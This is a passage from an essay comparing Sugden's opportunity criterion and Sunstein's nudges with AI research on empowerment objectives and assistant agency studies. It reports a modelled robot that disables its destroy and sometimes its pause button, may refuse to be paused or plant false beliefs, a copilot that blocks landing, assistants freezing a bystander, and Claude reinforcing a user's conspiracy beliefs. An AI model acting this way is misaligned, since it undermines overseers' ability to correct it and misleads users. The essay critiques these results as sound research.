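Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and two co-authors as part of the evidence for the hunch. In 2012 two manufacturers admitted overstating the fuel economy of some models, and the official ratings fell although the cars stayed the same. Buyers valued the cars only 15 to 38 cents less for every extra dollar of fuel costs that the new ratings implied. If buyers neglect the other 62 to 85 cents, the economist can add between $372 and $510 in the example, and the mandate still passes without counting emissions.

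In *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioural economics?*, Sugden doubts that this was neglect. A buyer may also rely on her own experience, her friends' reports and how she drives. She may distrust official ratings, which in this case had just turned out to be wrong. If she never believed the old figure, she had little reason to respond fully to the new one. This is a plausible conjecture, which researchers could test by asking buyers what they expect to spend on fuel and comparing their answers with the official ratings.

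Even good evidence of neglect would not complete the contractarian argument, because the buyers themselves would have to accept it. Some avoid unfamiliar technology, for example, and would describe this as caution. Unless they accept the evidence, the 50 people who pay $10 more have no reason of their own to agree to the mandate, even if they are wrong about what they overlook. Their payment makes sense as a charge for pollution, but as a cure for inattention it makes people pay for a mistake that is supposedly costing them money already, and gives $15 a month to 30 people who never made it.

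Sunstein (2021) suggests in *Behaviorally informed mandates* that such mistakes might sometimes make mandates better than economic incentives. Sugden prefers a carbon tax, under which one driver might buy an efficient car while another makes fewer journeys or keeps her old car for longer.

### What the opportunity standard permits

Moving the fruit to the front of the counter leaves every customer with the same options, so the Individual Opportunity Criterion neither forbids nor recommends it. The criterion also permits text messages for Luke and a label for the vegetarian. Sugden objects to the claim that a nudge carries out people's own judgements when they have made no such judgements.

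Defaults are more complicated because changing them takes some effort. Suppose filling in a pension form is as much trouble to an employee as losing £5.

| | Trouble of keeping full pay | Trouble of joining the pension |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are out unless they opt in | None | £5 |
| Staff are in unless they opt out | £5 | None |
| Everyone must fill in a form | £5 | £5 |

If we count the effort of getting an option as we would count its price, switching from one default to the other makes one option easier to get and the other harder, so the criterion doesn't rank the two defaults. But it ranks both above requiring everyone to choose, which makes the default option harder to get and the other no easier. This is awkward for anyone who regards compulsory choice as the respectful alternative to nudging. The criterion also favours making the form easier, whichever default the employer picks.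 If leaving the pension takes a morning on the phone, automatic enrolment has made full pay considerably harder to get.

An employer who wants to justify automatic enrolment to her staff could ask how many of them are like Edna. Those who want to keep their full pay would lose £5 each, and might agree if she offered them something in return.

Defaults can also serve other purposes. Sunstein describes George, whose government makes wind power the default at a slightly higher price. If the aim is to reduce pollution, citizens can discuss the policy as they would a street lamp, by asking whether the benefit is worth what each of them pays, without claiming that George was making a mistake.

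Unlike nudges, bans and mandates remove options or make them more expensive. Sugden's approach allows them to prevent harm to others, and may allow them when the people they restrict have asked for the restriction. It doesn't support a ban meant to correct people who don't think they need correcting. Graphic cigarette warnings fall between nudges and bans. A smoker can still buy cigarettes, but not without the pictures, which some smokers would pay to avoid.

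### When the stakes are high

As Sugden paraphrases him, Sunstein replies that these problems are too important to let conceptual difficulties delay a response. He also accuses critics of "explainawaytion", which means inventing a sensible reason for whatever people do. These replies have some merit. We don't need a theory of rationality to stop a friend from boarding the wrong train. Jane's grandparents are poor evidence about her own health, and waiting for economists to agree on a definition of error could leave her at risk of a heart attack.

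But we know where the friend wants to go. High stakes don't make it easier to find out what Jane wants, and they make a wrong correction more harmful. Most of the benefits in the official analysis of fuel economy depended on the claim that Sugden disputes.

A government can also act without waiting for a theory of error. It can tell Jane about the risks, tax emissions because they harm other people, and make it easy for gamblers to lock their accounts. Or it can argue openly that some choices are bad for the people who make them, and ask voters to support a nudge for that reason. Sugden says his argument doesn't show that such paternalism is wrong. He asks its advocates to defend it as paternalism, so that people like Jane know what they are voting for.

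## AI objectives that expand people's options

A financial adviser can recommend a larger pension without knowing what the client will spend it on. Some AI researchers have tried to build assistants that similarly help people without first working out what they want. More often, researchers design an assistant to infer a person's goals from her behaviour and then help her achieve them. But people act inconsistently and change their minds, so this approach requires a theory of how their behaviour relates to their goals. Behavioural economists faced the same difficulty when they tried to purify preferences.

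The alternative is to give the assistant an objective that depends on what the person can do. Most of this work uses empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence which future states occur.

### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005, using information theory. If A is what a person does and S is the state that results, her empowerment is

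E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before seeing what the person does, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information her action carries about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she could divide her choices among the available actions.

Suppose Ruth is in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to take any door, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, the same as for two coin tosses. Seeing which door she takes removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, she can reach only three different rooms, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

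Empowerment also depends on how reliable her actions are. If each of a lift's two buttons takes her to the right floor 90 per cent of the time and to the other floor otherwise, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the buttons take her to the right floor only half the time, it is zero. She might still end up on either floor, but her choice of button doesn't affect which one.

Researchers first used empowerment mainly to give a machine a goal when it had no other task. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. Some assistants tried to infer which square she was heading for, while another made as many different outcomes as possible available to her.

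| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. She waited beside it, which gave them no further clues about her goal, so they never moved the block. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

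Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a spacecraft in a video game with the help of a software copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for keeping the craft where random moves would lead to widely spread positions. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the reward. But when the researchers gave the reward too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because the craft could go almost anywhere until it landed.

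### Control over what people actually do

Klyubin's measure covers every way a person could behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with effective empowerment, the information that the person's actions carry about future states, given how she actually behaves. This is easier to estimate because the assistant can learn from watching her. It learns to predict future states with and without knowing her latest action, and the difference between the predictions indicates how much the action matters. The assistant then tries to keep effective empowerment high over time.

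The method was tested in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitated human play controlled one cook, and the assistant controlled the other. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 on average with the new method, 39 with an assistant that inferred the other cook's objective, and 69 with one that moved at random. The gap between the last two scores suggests that acting on a wrong guess about someone's aims can be worse than acting at random.

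Someone like Sugden never chooses Coke but wants it to be available. If he orders coffee every time, his order carries no information, because an observer could have predicted it. Effective empowerment is based on actual behaviour, so his is zero at the counter whether or not the menu includes Coke. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have no reason to keep Coke available for him, but one that maximised Klyubin's original measure would.

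Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, empowering people more effectively raises the guaranteed minimum for how well they achieve their objectives on average. The proof assumes that each person has a fixed objective and usually chooses actions that serve it. It also assumes that people's objectives are spread evenly over everything they could aim for. The assistant doesn't need to know anyone's objective, but the proof doesn't cover people who lack a stable one.

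Myers and colleagues themselves point out a more basic problem. A couple who have a child will have far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Having a child, like landing a spacecraft, means giving up options for something the person wants more. An assistant that only tries to keep options open cannot recognise when someone has good reason to close them.

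### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then depends on a decision the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop at the first real choice.

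The next piece of code the programmer writes carries information about the rest of the program. The amount can't be greater than the uncertainty about that piece itself:

I(next; future) = H(next) − H(next | future) ≤ H(next)

If the next piece is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little control over the program, so the assistant can write it for her. To build training examples, the researchers cut finished programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of what came next. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the next four pieces have probabilities of 98, 97, 95 and 50 per cent. The first three have a combined probability of about 90 per cent, but adding the fourth lowers this to 45 per cent, so the training example stops after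 the third.

This method needs no ratings from users, and another language model wrote the training programs as attempts at 4,138 competition problems.

Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used the new method, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions. Participants didn't know which was which.

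| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Going by the averages, each person accepted fewer of its suggestions (about 17, against about 21 for the other assistant), so its main advantage was that people had roughly 120 fewer bad suggestions to ignore. Comparing it with an untrained model also doesn't show whether the benefit came from the empowerment objective or would come from any training that makes an assistant stop sooner.

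Ellis and colleagues made that comparison by having a larger language model simulate programmers. It wrote code a little at a time and accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestions on 554 competition problems. The table gives the share of problems it solved with each assistant, next to the best result from any other version of the same assistant model.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
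|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The new method did best in every comparison. The paper's headline improvement of 192 per cent matches the first row if we compare 28.2 per cent with the 9.7 per cent achieved by a version trained to write the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The improvement over the untrained model, which did better than that version, is 66 per cent. With Qwen3-8B helping the Llama programmer, the improvement is only 10 per cent.

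The assistant doesn't try to infer the programmer's overall goal, but it still has to predict what she will write next. It also treats a choice as important if it is hard to predict, which isn't always right. For example, it may be hard to guess whether she will call a variable "total" or "sum", and her choice affects the text of every later line that uses the name, but it doesn't change what the program does.

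### When helping one person hinders another

An assistant that gives its user more control may take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of calendar software that repeatedly reserves the best meeting rooms for a manager, which gives the manager more flexibility and the rest of the team less.

They say that an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment with it than with a reference assistant. If J is the bystander's total effective empowerment over time, with later moments counting for less, the loss is

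D = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

and the bystander is disempowered if D is greater than zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

Each experiment took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walked towards their own goals, and each got a new goal after reaching the old one. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

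| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With empowerment as the objective, the range was 27 to 56 per cent. The paper's summary gives an overall range of 27 to 96 per cent, but the highest figure comes from an assistant that infers goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that he would move at random, so there was less to gain from stopping him.

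Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed him because doing so didn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have let him out. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, he lost nothing. The result therefore depends on what we think the bystander was entitled to expect, much as Sugden's strong criterion depends on what people own before they trade.

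As an obvious remedy, the assistant could maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Adding the bystander to the objective increased his empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possibility, and the experiment can't establish how much the user should give up for the bystander.

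### From attainable goals to a measure of human power

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed a measure that covers everyone an AI system affects. They introduced it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The measure starts from goals people might have, such as being in a certain room, without guessing which ones they have.

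For each possible goal g, the system estimates a person's ability to attain it, C(g). This is 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the probability that she will, reduced for each step it takes. Her individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a goal she can reliably attain counts for more than several that she might not. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

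Suppose Ruth can choose between two buses, each certain to take her to a different town. Ignoring travel time, her two goals contribute 1² + 1² = 2, which gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Now suppose each bus goes to one of two towns, depending on a coin toss, and all four towns are different. She can try for any of the four, but her chance of getting there is one half. The goals contribute 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives her log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. If the probabilities were not squared (ζ = 1), the two situations would count as equal. The second set of buses gives Ruth less control, though an economist might reasonably prefer it for someone who likes surprises.

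The next formula combines everyone's power at a given moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers all the people and ξ determines how much extra weight goes to those with the least power. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that the system would have no reason to take away one person's last choice between two goals in order to benefit another. If Ann and Bob each have 1 bit, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If Bob loses one of his two goals, his term alone rises to 1, so P falls however much Ann gains.

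But this protection fails when more people benefit. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cass can each attain either of two goals, so the sum is 1.5. If Bob loses one of his and the other two can now choose among eight goals each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and P goes up. In general, according to the 2026 paper, Bob's last choice is safe against any gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with the same power as he does. ξ has to be 10 to protect him against gains to about a thousand others, and about 33 to protect him against gains to everyone else on Earth. Whoever sets ξ decides how many people must benefit before the system may take away someone's last choice.

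Finally, the system has to consider the future. In its simplest version, long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP)]

where the sum covers present and future moments, E is an average over what might happen, and γ makes later moments count for less. The parameter η penalises futures in which people have a lot of power at some times and very little at others. The system favours actions that lead to higher values of L but doesn't always take the one with the highest value, because the formula has probably left out something important about power.

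### Predicted behaviour, from menus to off switches

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. Their other predictions come from mathematical examples.

One prediction is that the system will avoid giving people too many options, because in the model people make more mistakes when the menu is longer. If β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19. In the same model, she would get the option she wanted only 53 per cent of the time with 19 options, compared with 83 per cent with five. The longer menu still scores higher because the extra goals count for more in the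 formula than the lost accuracy, but the person choosing might prefer the shorter one.

The system should also ask people to confirm their instructions. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Her ability to get what she wants is 0.89 if the system obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice, so it asks once. The system should commit in advance to how it will respond to her instructions, because people can plan better when they know what a machine will do.

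AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to be corrigible in many situations, but their analysis of an off switch is less reassuring. They consider a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot disables the destroy button in most cases, because a person who destroyed it would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves the pause button working. But in an example where the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot leaves the button working only if the chance that she presses it at any given moment is below about one in 11. If the gap were 50 bits instead of 10, the chance would have to be about one in 50 or less.

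So the more useful the robot calculates itself to be, the more reason it has to disable the button. This is a serious problem, since people may want to pause a robot because its calculations are wrong. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might sometimes refuse to be paused, or give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them coordinate. They aren't sure this behaviour is undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased human power by their measure, but that is reassuring only to someone who already trusts the measure. They call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail, and suggest a penalty to discourage the system from deceiving people.

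### Reachable states and permitted trades

Like Sugden's approach, these measures don't require a person's preferences to be coherent in order to count what she can do. But what counts as an option sometimes differs. Suppose Sugden has to buy one drink and always chooses coffee for £2 if it is available.

| | Only coffee for £2 | Coffee or Coke, £2 each | Coffee for £2, or the same coffee for £3 |
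|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin's empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Individual Opportunity Criterion | | More opportunity than coffee alone | No more opportunity than coffee alone |

In the last column, Klyubin's measure treats the chance to overpay as extra control, because having a coffee and £1 less is a different state of the world. Heitzig and Potham's measure does the same if every final state is a possible goal. By Sugden's criterion, the £3 coffee adds nothing because it is a dominated option. A programmer could remove such goals from the list, but then she would have to decide what people might want. She would also have to decide how finely to divide the goals, because splitting "in the kitchen" into "by the sink" and "by the stove" makes a person seem more powerful.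 Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem, which also affects any attempt to measure freedom by counting options.

The AI measures also rely much more on predictions of behaviour. Sugden's market theorem hardly refers to people's choices, whereas Heitzig and Potham's system needs to predict what each person would do if she had each possible goal. This is less demanding than finding out what she prefers, but it still treats her goals as separate from her choices. Suppose Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. To calculate his power, the system needs to know how often he would end up with cake if his goal were fruit. That question makes sense if he has a goal and sometimes reaches for the wrong plate, but much less sense if he has no goal until he sees the counter.

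The two approaches also serve different purposes. Sugden's strong criterion tests which trades are open to people and needn't rank every arrangement. A machine that has to choose an action needs to compare all the outcomes it could bring about, so these researchers give it a number to increase. A copilot built to increase that number can end up refusing to land, whereas Sugden's approach gives nobody a reason to stop a person from using up one of her options.

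Using the number also makes the machine act as a social planner when its actions affect more than one person. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, other people's gains can outweigh Bob's loss, and the joint objective in the grid experiments trades off the user and the bystander in the same way. Neither requires anyone's consent. In Sugden's market, a manager who wanted a colleague's meeting room would have to offer something the colleague would accept. The market wouldn't allow the manager's assistant to freeze the colleague in the corridor, though it could still leave him worse off, as Ann was when the price of apples rose.

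## What an opportunity standard would ask of an AI assistant

Most people use AI by talking to an assistant, to get a recipe, a letter or advice about a job. No published work appears to apply Sugden's criterion to such assistants. Even *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which surveys many alternatives to preference satisfaction, doesn't cite him. This section therefore extends his argument in a way he might not accept.

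### How assistants learn what people want

Developers often train assistants on people's choices between possible answers. A common way to interpret such choices is to assume that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the option's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If a savings bond is worth 1 more to Ruth than a share fund, and β is 1, she picks the bond 73 per cent of the time.

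Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from this model systematically, not only at random. The wording of the options doesn't appear in the formula, so under the model Ruth is equally likely to pick the bond however anyone describes it. Researchers can add known biases to the model, but they may miss some. They can also try to learn the biases from behaviour, but many explanations will fit the same behaviour. If Joe keeps taking cake, he may like cake and choose well, or hate cake and always choose what he likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd one.

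So the assistant's designers have to decide what counts as a mistake, as economists do when they purify preferences. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly argues that an AI that served the preferences people would have if they were informed and rational could avoid many errors, but would need "a corrective lens or filter" for the preferences it observes.

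### Why doing a task can be help

An assistant that tried to increase Ruth's options with everything it did would be a poor secretary, because some of the tasks she wants done don't increase them. Booking a train she asks for uses up her money and rules out other trains. Writing a thank-you letter that she could have written herself doesn't add to the letters she could send. It may save her half an hour, but she might want the letter written even if she had nothing else to do.

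It makes more sense to ask when Ruth gained an option. She could already write the letter or leave it unwritten, and her opportunity set grew when the assistant became available, because she could then also have it written for her. When she asks for the letter, she uses one of her options. Sugden's café owner likewise serves her customers by having crab sandwiches ready, and has no duty to keep their options open after lunch.

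On this reading, an assistant serves people's opportunities mostly by doing what they ask. The standard differs from simple obedience when a person's instructions conflict or leave a lot open, or when the assistant has influenced what the person wants.

### Three difficult requests

| | Follow the instruction | Purify the preference | Protect the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request changes with the wording | Act on the latest request | Work out her true attitude to risk | Describe both options fully and let her choose |
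| She asks for a lock on an app, then demands access | Open it, because she asked last | Decide which request was the mistake | Let her set the terms of the lock in advance |
| She asks for a hotel | Show some that match her words | Show the one she would choose if fully informed | Show a varied list and an easy way to see the rest |

Suppose Ruth has £5,000 to save. On Monday she asks where it will be safe, and the assistant moves it into a bond. On Thursday she asks how to stop inflation eating into it, and the assistant moves it into a share fund. If each switch between the two costs £25 and she keeps changing her wording, four switches will cost her £100 and leave her back in the bond.

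The wording may carry information, because someone who asks for safety may want something different from someone who worries about inflation. The assistant can check by describing the risks and likely returns of both options. It should also correct factual mistakes, such as a belief by Ruth that she can withdraw from the bond at any time. If her choice still depends on the description, a purifying assistant has to decide which choice reflects her true preference. An assistant that protects her opportunities tells her what a switch costs and makes it if she still wants it.

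The drawback is that Ruth may have got an assistant so that she wouldn't have to read about bonds. She can tell it to decide for her, and that option is valuable too. But if she does, the opportunity standard gives the assistant little guidance beyond avoiding pointless fees.

The video app is a harder case. On Sunday Ruth asks the assistant to block it until Friday, and to refuse if she asks for it back. On Wednesday she asks for it back. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorise from goals that somebody else imposes on them. That is a good reason for the assistant not to block the app on its own initiative. But Ruth authorised the block on Sunday and withdrew her permission on Wednesday, so the distinction doesn't settle what the assistant should do now.

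As with the locked savings accounts, she gains an option when the assistant offers the lock and loses one when it enforces the lock. But an assistant can be more flexible than a bank. On Sunday it can ask how she wants it to treat a change of mind. She might choose a two-hour delay, which would outlast a passing mood, with an exception for emergencies, such as needing a video about a burst pipe. If she distrusts her judgment on Wednesday, she can ask for a longer delay. It seems wise to cap the delay, especially if the assistant also controls her bank account or front door.

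Finally, suppose Ruth asks for a hotel in a city that has 400, and the assistant shows her two. As in the cafeteria, her opportunity set hasn't changed, because she can still book any of the others, but in practice she may never look past the list.

The standard clearly rules out some lists. If the assistant offers Ruth a room for £120 and leaves out the same room at £105, it is steering her to a dominated option. The standard is less helpful for choosing between hotels that differ, though Kreps's model of flexibility can help with some of these choices. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Ruth will want somewhere quiet and a 40 per cent chance that she will want somewhere central. The right kind of hotel is worth 10 to her and the wrong kind 4. A list of two quiet hotels is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on average, while a list with one of each is worth 10 because she can pick whichever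 kind she turns out to want. So an assistant that is unsure what she wants should show her more than its best guess. But it still has to guess what she might want, and its list will be poor for a guest who cares only about something it didn't consider, such as the decor.

### Agreed roles, capabilities and choice engines

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an assistant by the standards of its role. They think a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a user wants and doesn't carry her preferences over from one setting to another without reason. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. They argue that developers already train assistants partly by these standards, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or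 harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

Much of this agrees with Sugden, and defining an assistant's role can settle questions that his criterion leaves open. For example, people could agree that an assistant should honour a lock for at most a day. Laukkonen and colleagues note that developers already publish specifications for their models' behaviour, which could include such a rule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such standards for mutual benefit, which sounds close to Sugden's contractarian approach. But where people haven't agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an AI follow norms that people hypothetically would agree to. Somebody then has to work out what those people would accept, so Sugden's complaint about Rawls applies again. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also warns that the quality of real negotiation may depend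 on whether a community has the institutions to support it.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach. They represent what a person manages to do and be as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s is the society she lives in, c is her own characteristics and f is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of all the results she could achieve by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. Suppose an older man owns a shelf of books but can no longer see well enough to read. Another book adds nothing to his freedom, but an assistant that reads aloud adds a great deal.

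Sugden can accept this example, since he counts only what people have the power to do. London and Heidari then object to defining assistance as helping someone reach whatever goal she sets, because the goal may be trivial and do nothing for her well-being. In their view, real assistance advances the plans that matter to her. Sugden would probably disagree. Their aim is sensible for a designer deciding what to build, but an assistant that applied the test to each request would have to decide whether Ruth's wish to watch old quiz shows was important enough to deserve help. This is less of a danger because London and Heidari don't currently intend anyone to automate their criteria.

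Sunstein is more willing to correct people. He proposes "choice engines", which *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as AI systems, authorised or required by law, that would inform consumers and help them overcome biases. They are meant to reduce the harm people do to their future selves, and might also nudge or require consumers to consider harm to others.

An engine that shows Ruth what each car will cost to run makes her options easier to compare, so the opportunity standard permits it. If it instead ranks the cars based on a judgment about how much she should care about fuel, it has all the problems of the fuel-economy mandates. The article also acknowledges that the engines themselves might be biased.

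The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises a different objection. Someone who lets an algorithm guide every important choice for a decade will still be free to ignore it, but may no longer be able to judge when to ignore it. This is a prediction, and it applies to good human advisers as well. But the opportunity criterion can't detect this loss, because every option is still available.

### What two studies count as a loss of agency

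In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic, or her actions less consistent with her values. Transcripts rarely reveal what people value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms.

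Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases across all three harms was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. These figures are rough. The classifier was within one level of a human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so someone who always guessed "mild" would be within one level of three of them.

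The definition depends on authentic values, which the researchers describe as deeper than passing preferences. It doesn't depend on how many options a person has, so even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. It doesn't depend on skills alone either, since losing the ability to navigate by the stars does no harm to someone with GPS. Sugden would object to the reliance on authentic values for the same reason that he rejects the unified self of self-determination theory. The part about false beliefs is easier to defend, because we can see that an assistant has misinformed Ruth without a theory of her true self.

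Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, so an assistant that learned only from such ratings might learn to give more disempowering answers. But in a separate test on 360 invented prompts, the researchers used a standard model of human preferences to choose among up to 32 answers, and this did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. They allow that the ratings may show a lasting human desire to defer to others, which a contractarian would have some reason to respect.

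In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 assistants on six behaviours related to agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions. One language model wrote 500 requests for each behaviour, and another graded the assistants' answers. The last column of the table applies the opportunity standard to each behaviour.

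| Behaviour that earns points | Average score | Does the opportunity standard favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a user's unusual values | 41.6% | Yes |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% | Only if she can still get a recommendation |
| Declining to be a partner, friend or professional adviser | 37.2% | Only where the assistant would be promising something it can't do |
| Correcting a false statement without being asked | 30.7% | Yes, if the mistake affects what she thinks she can do |
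| Guiding a student without giving the answer | 30.5% | Yes, because the student asked for this |
| Asking for missing information | 12.8% | Yes, if she can skip the question |

The assistants date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now less interesting than what the tests measure. In the tests of unusual values, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than money, and an assistant loses points for steering her back towards money. This penalty fits Sugden's example of the stamp collector. In the tests of important decisions, a user asks the assistant to decide something like whether she should quit her job, and says she will do what it recommends. An assistant that decides for her loses points. By the opportunity standard, she could already think it through alone, and a refusal takes away the option she asked for. The assistant should still tell her that it knows very little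 about her job.

People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The grading model's agreement with the average person was higher, at 0.58, but only 0.29 for encouraging learning. A developer who trained an assistant to score well on this test would be choosing one contested idea of agency for everyone.

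### When the assistant shapes what people want

Sugden's responsible person accepts her choices as her own even when the context affects them. But unlike the shop that sold Sugden a sweet drink, an assistant can spend a year learning what Ruth responds to, influence what she wants, and then provide it.

Suppose a user suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her. The assistant agrees, she gives it a thumbs-up, and it agrees more firmly the next time. This doesn't violate the opportunity criterion, because she asked for the assistant's opinion every time and can still ask somebody else. Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations, in which Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy and the user's story grew.

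They also found about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many of these people regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". By Sugden's standard the messages were their own, because they asked for the words and chose to send them. This seems reasonable for one message, but it is harder to accept if someone has relied on scripts for months and no longer knows what she would have written herself. In that case the assistant has supplied both the message and much of her reason for sending it.

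Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat such influence as the central problem. They propose that an assistant should try to improve a person's well-being only within certain limits. Two restrict how far and how fast it may change her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Another requires her to endorse the result when she looks back on it. That test would be weak alone, because an assistant that changed what Ruth wanted could also have changed what she endorsed. The limits on influence help, but somebody has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline in some cases, such as addiction.

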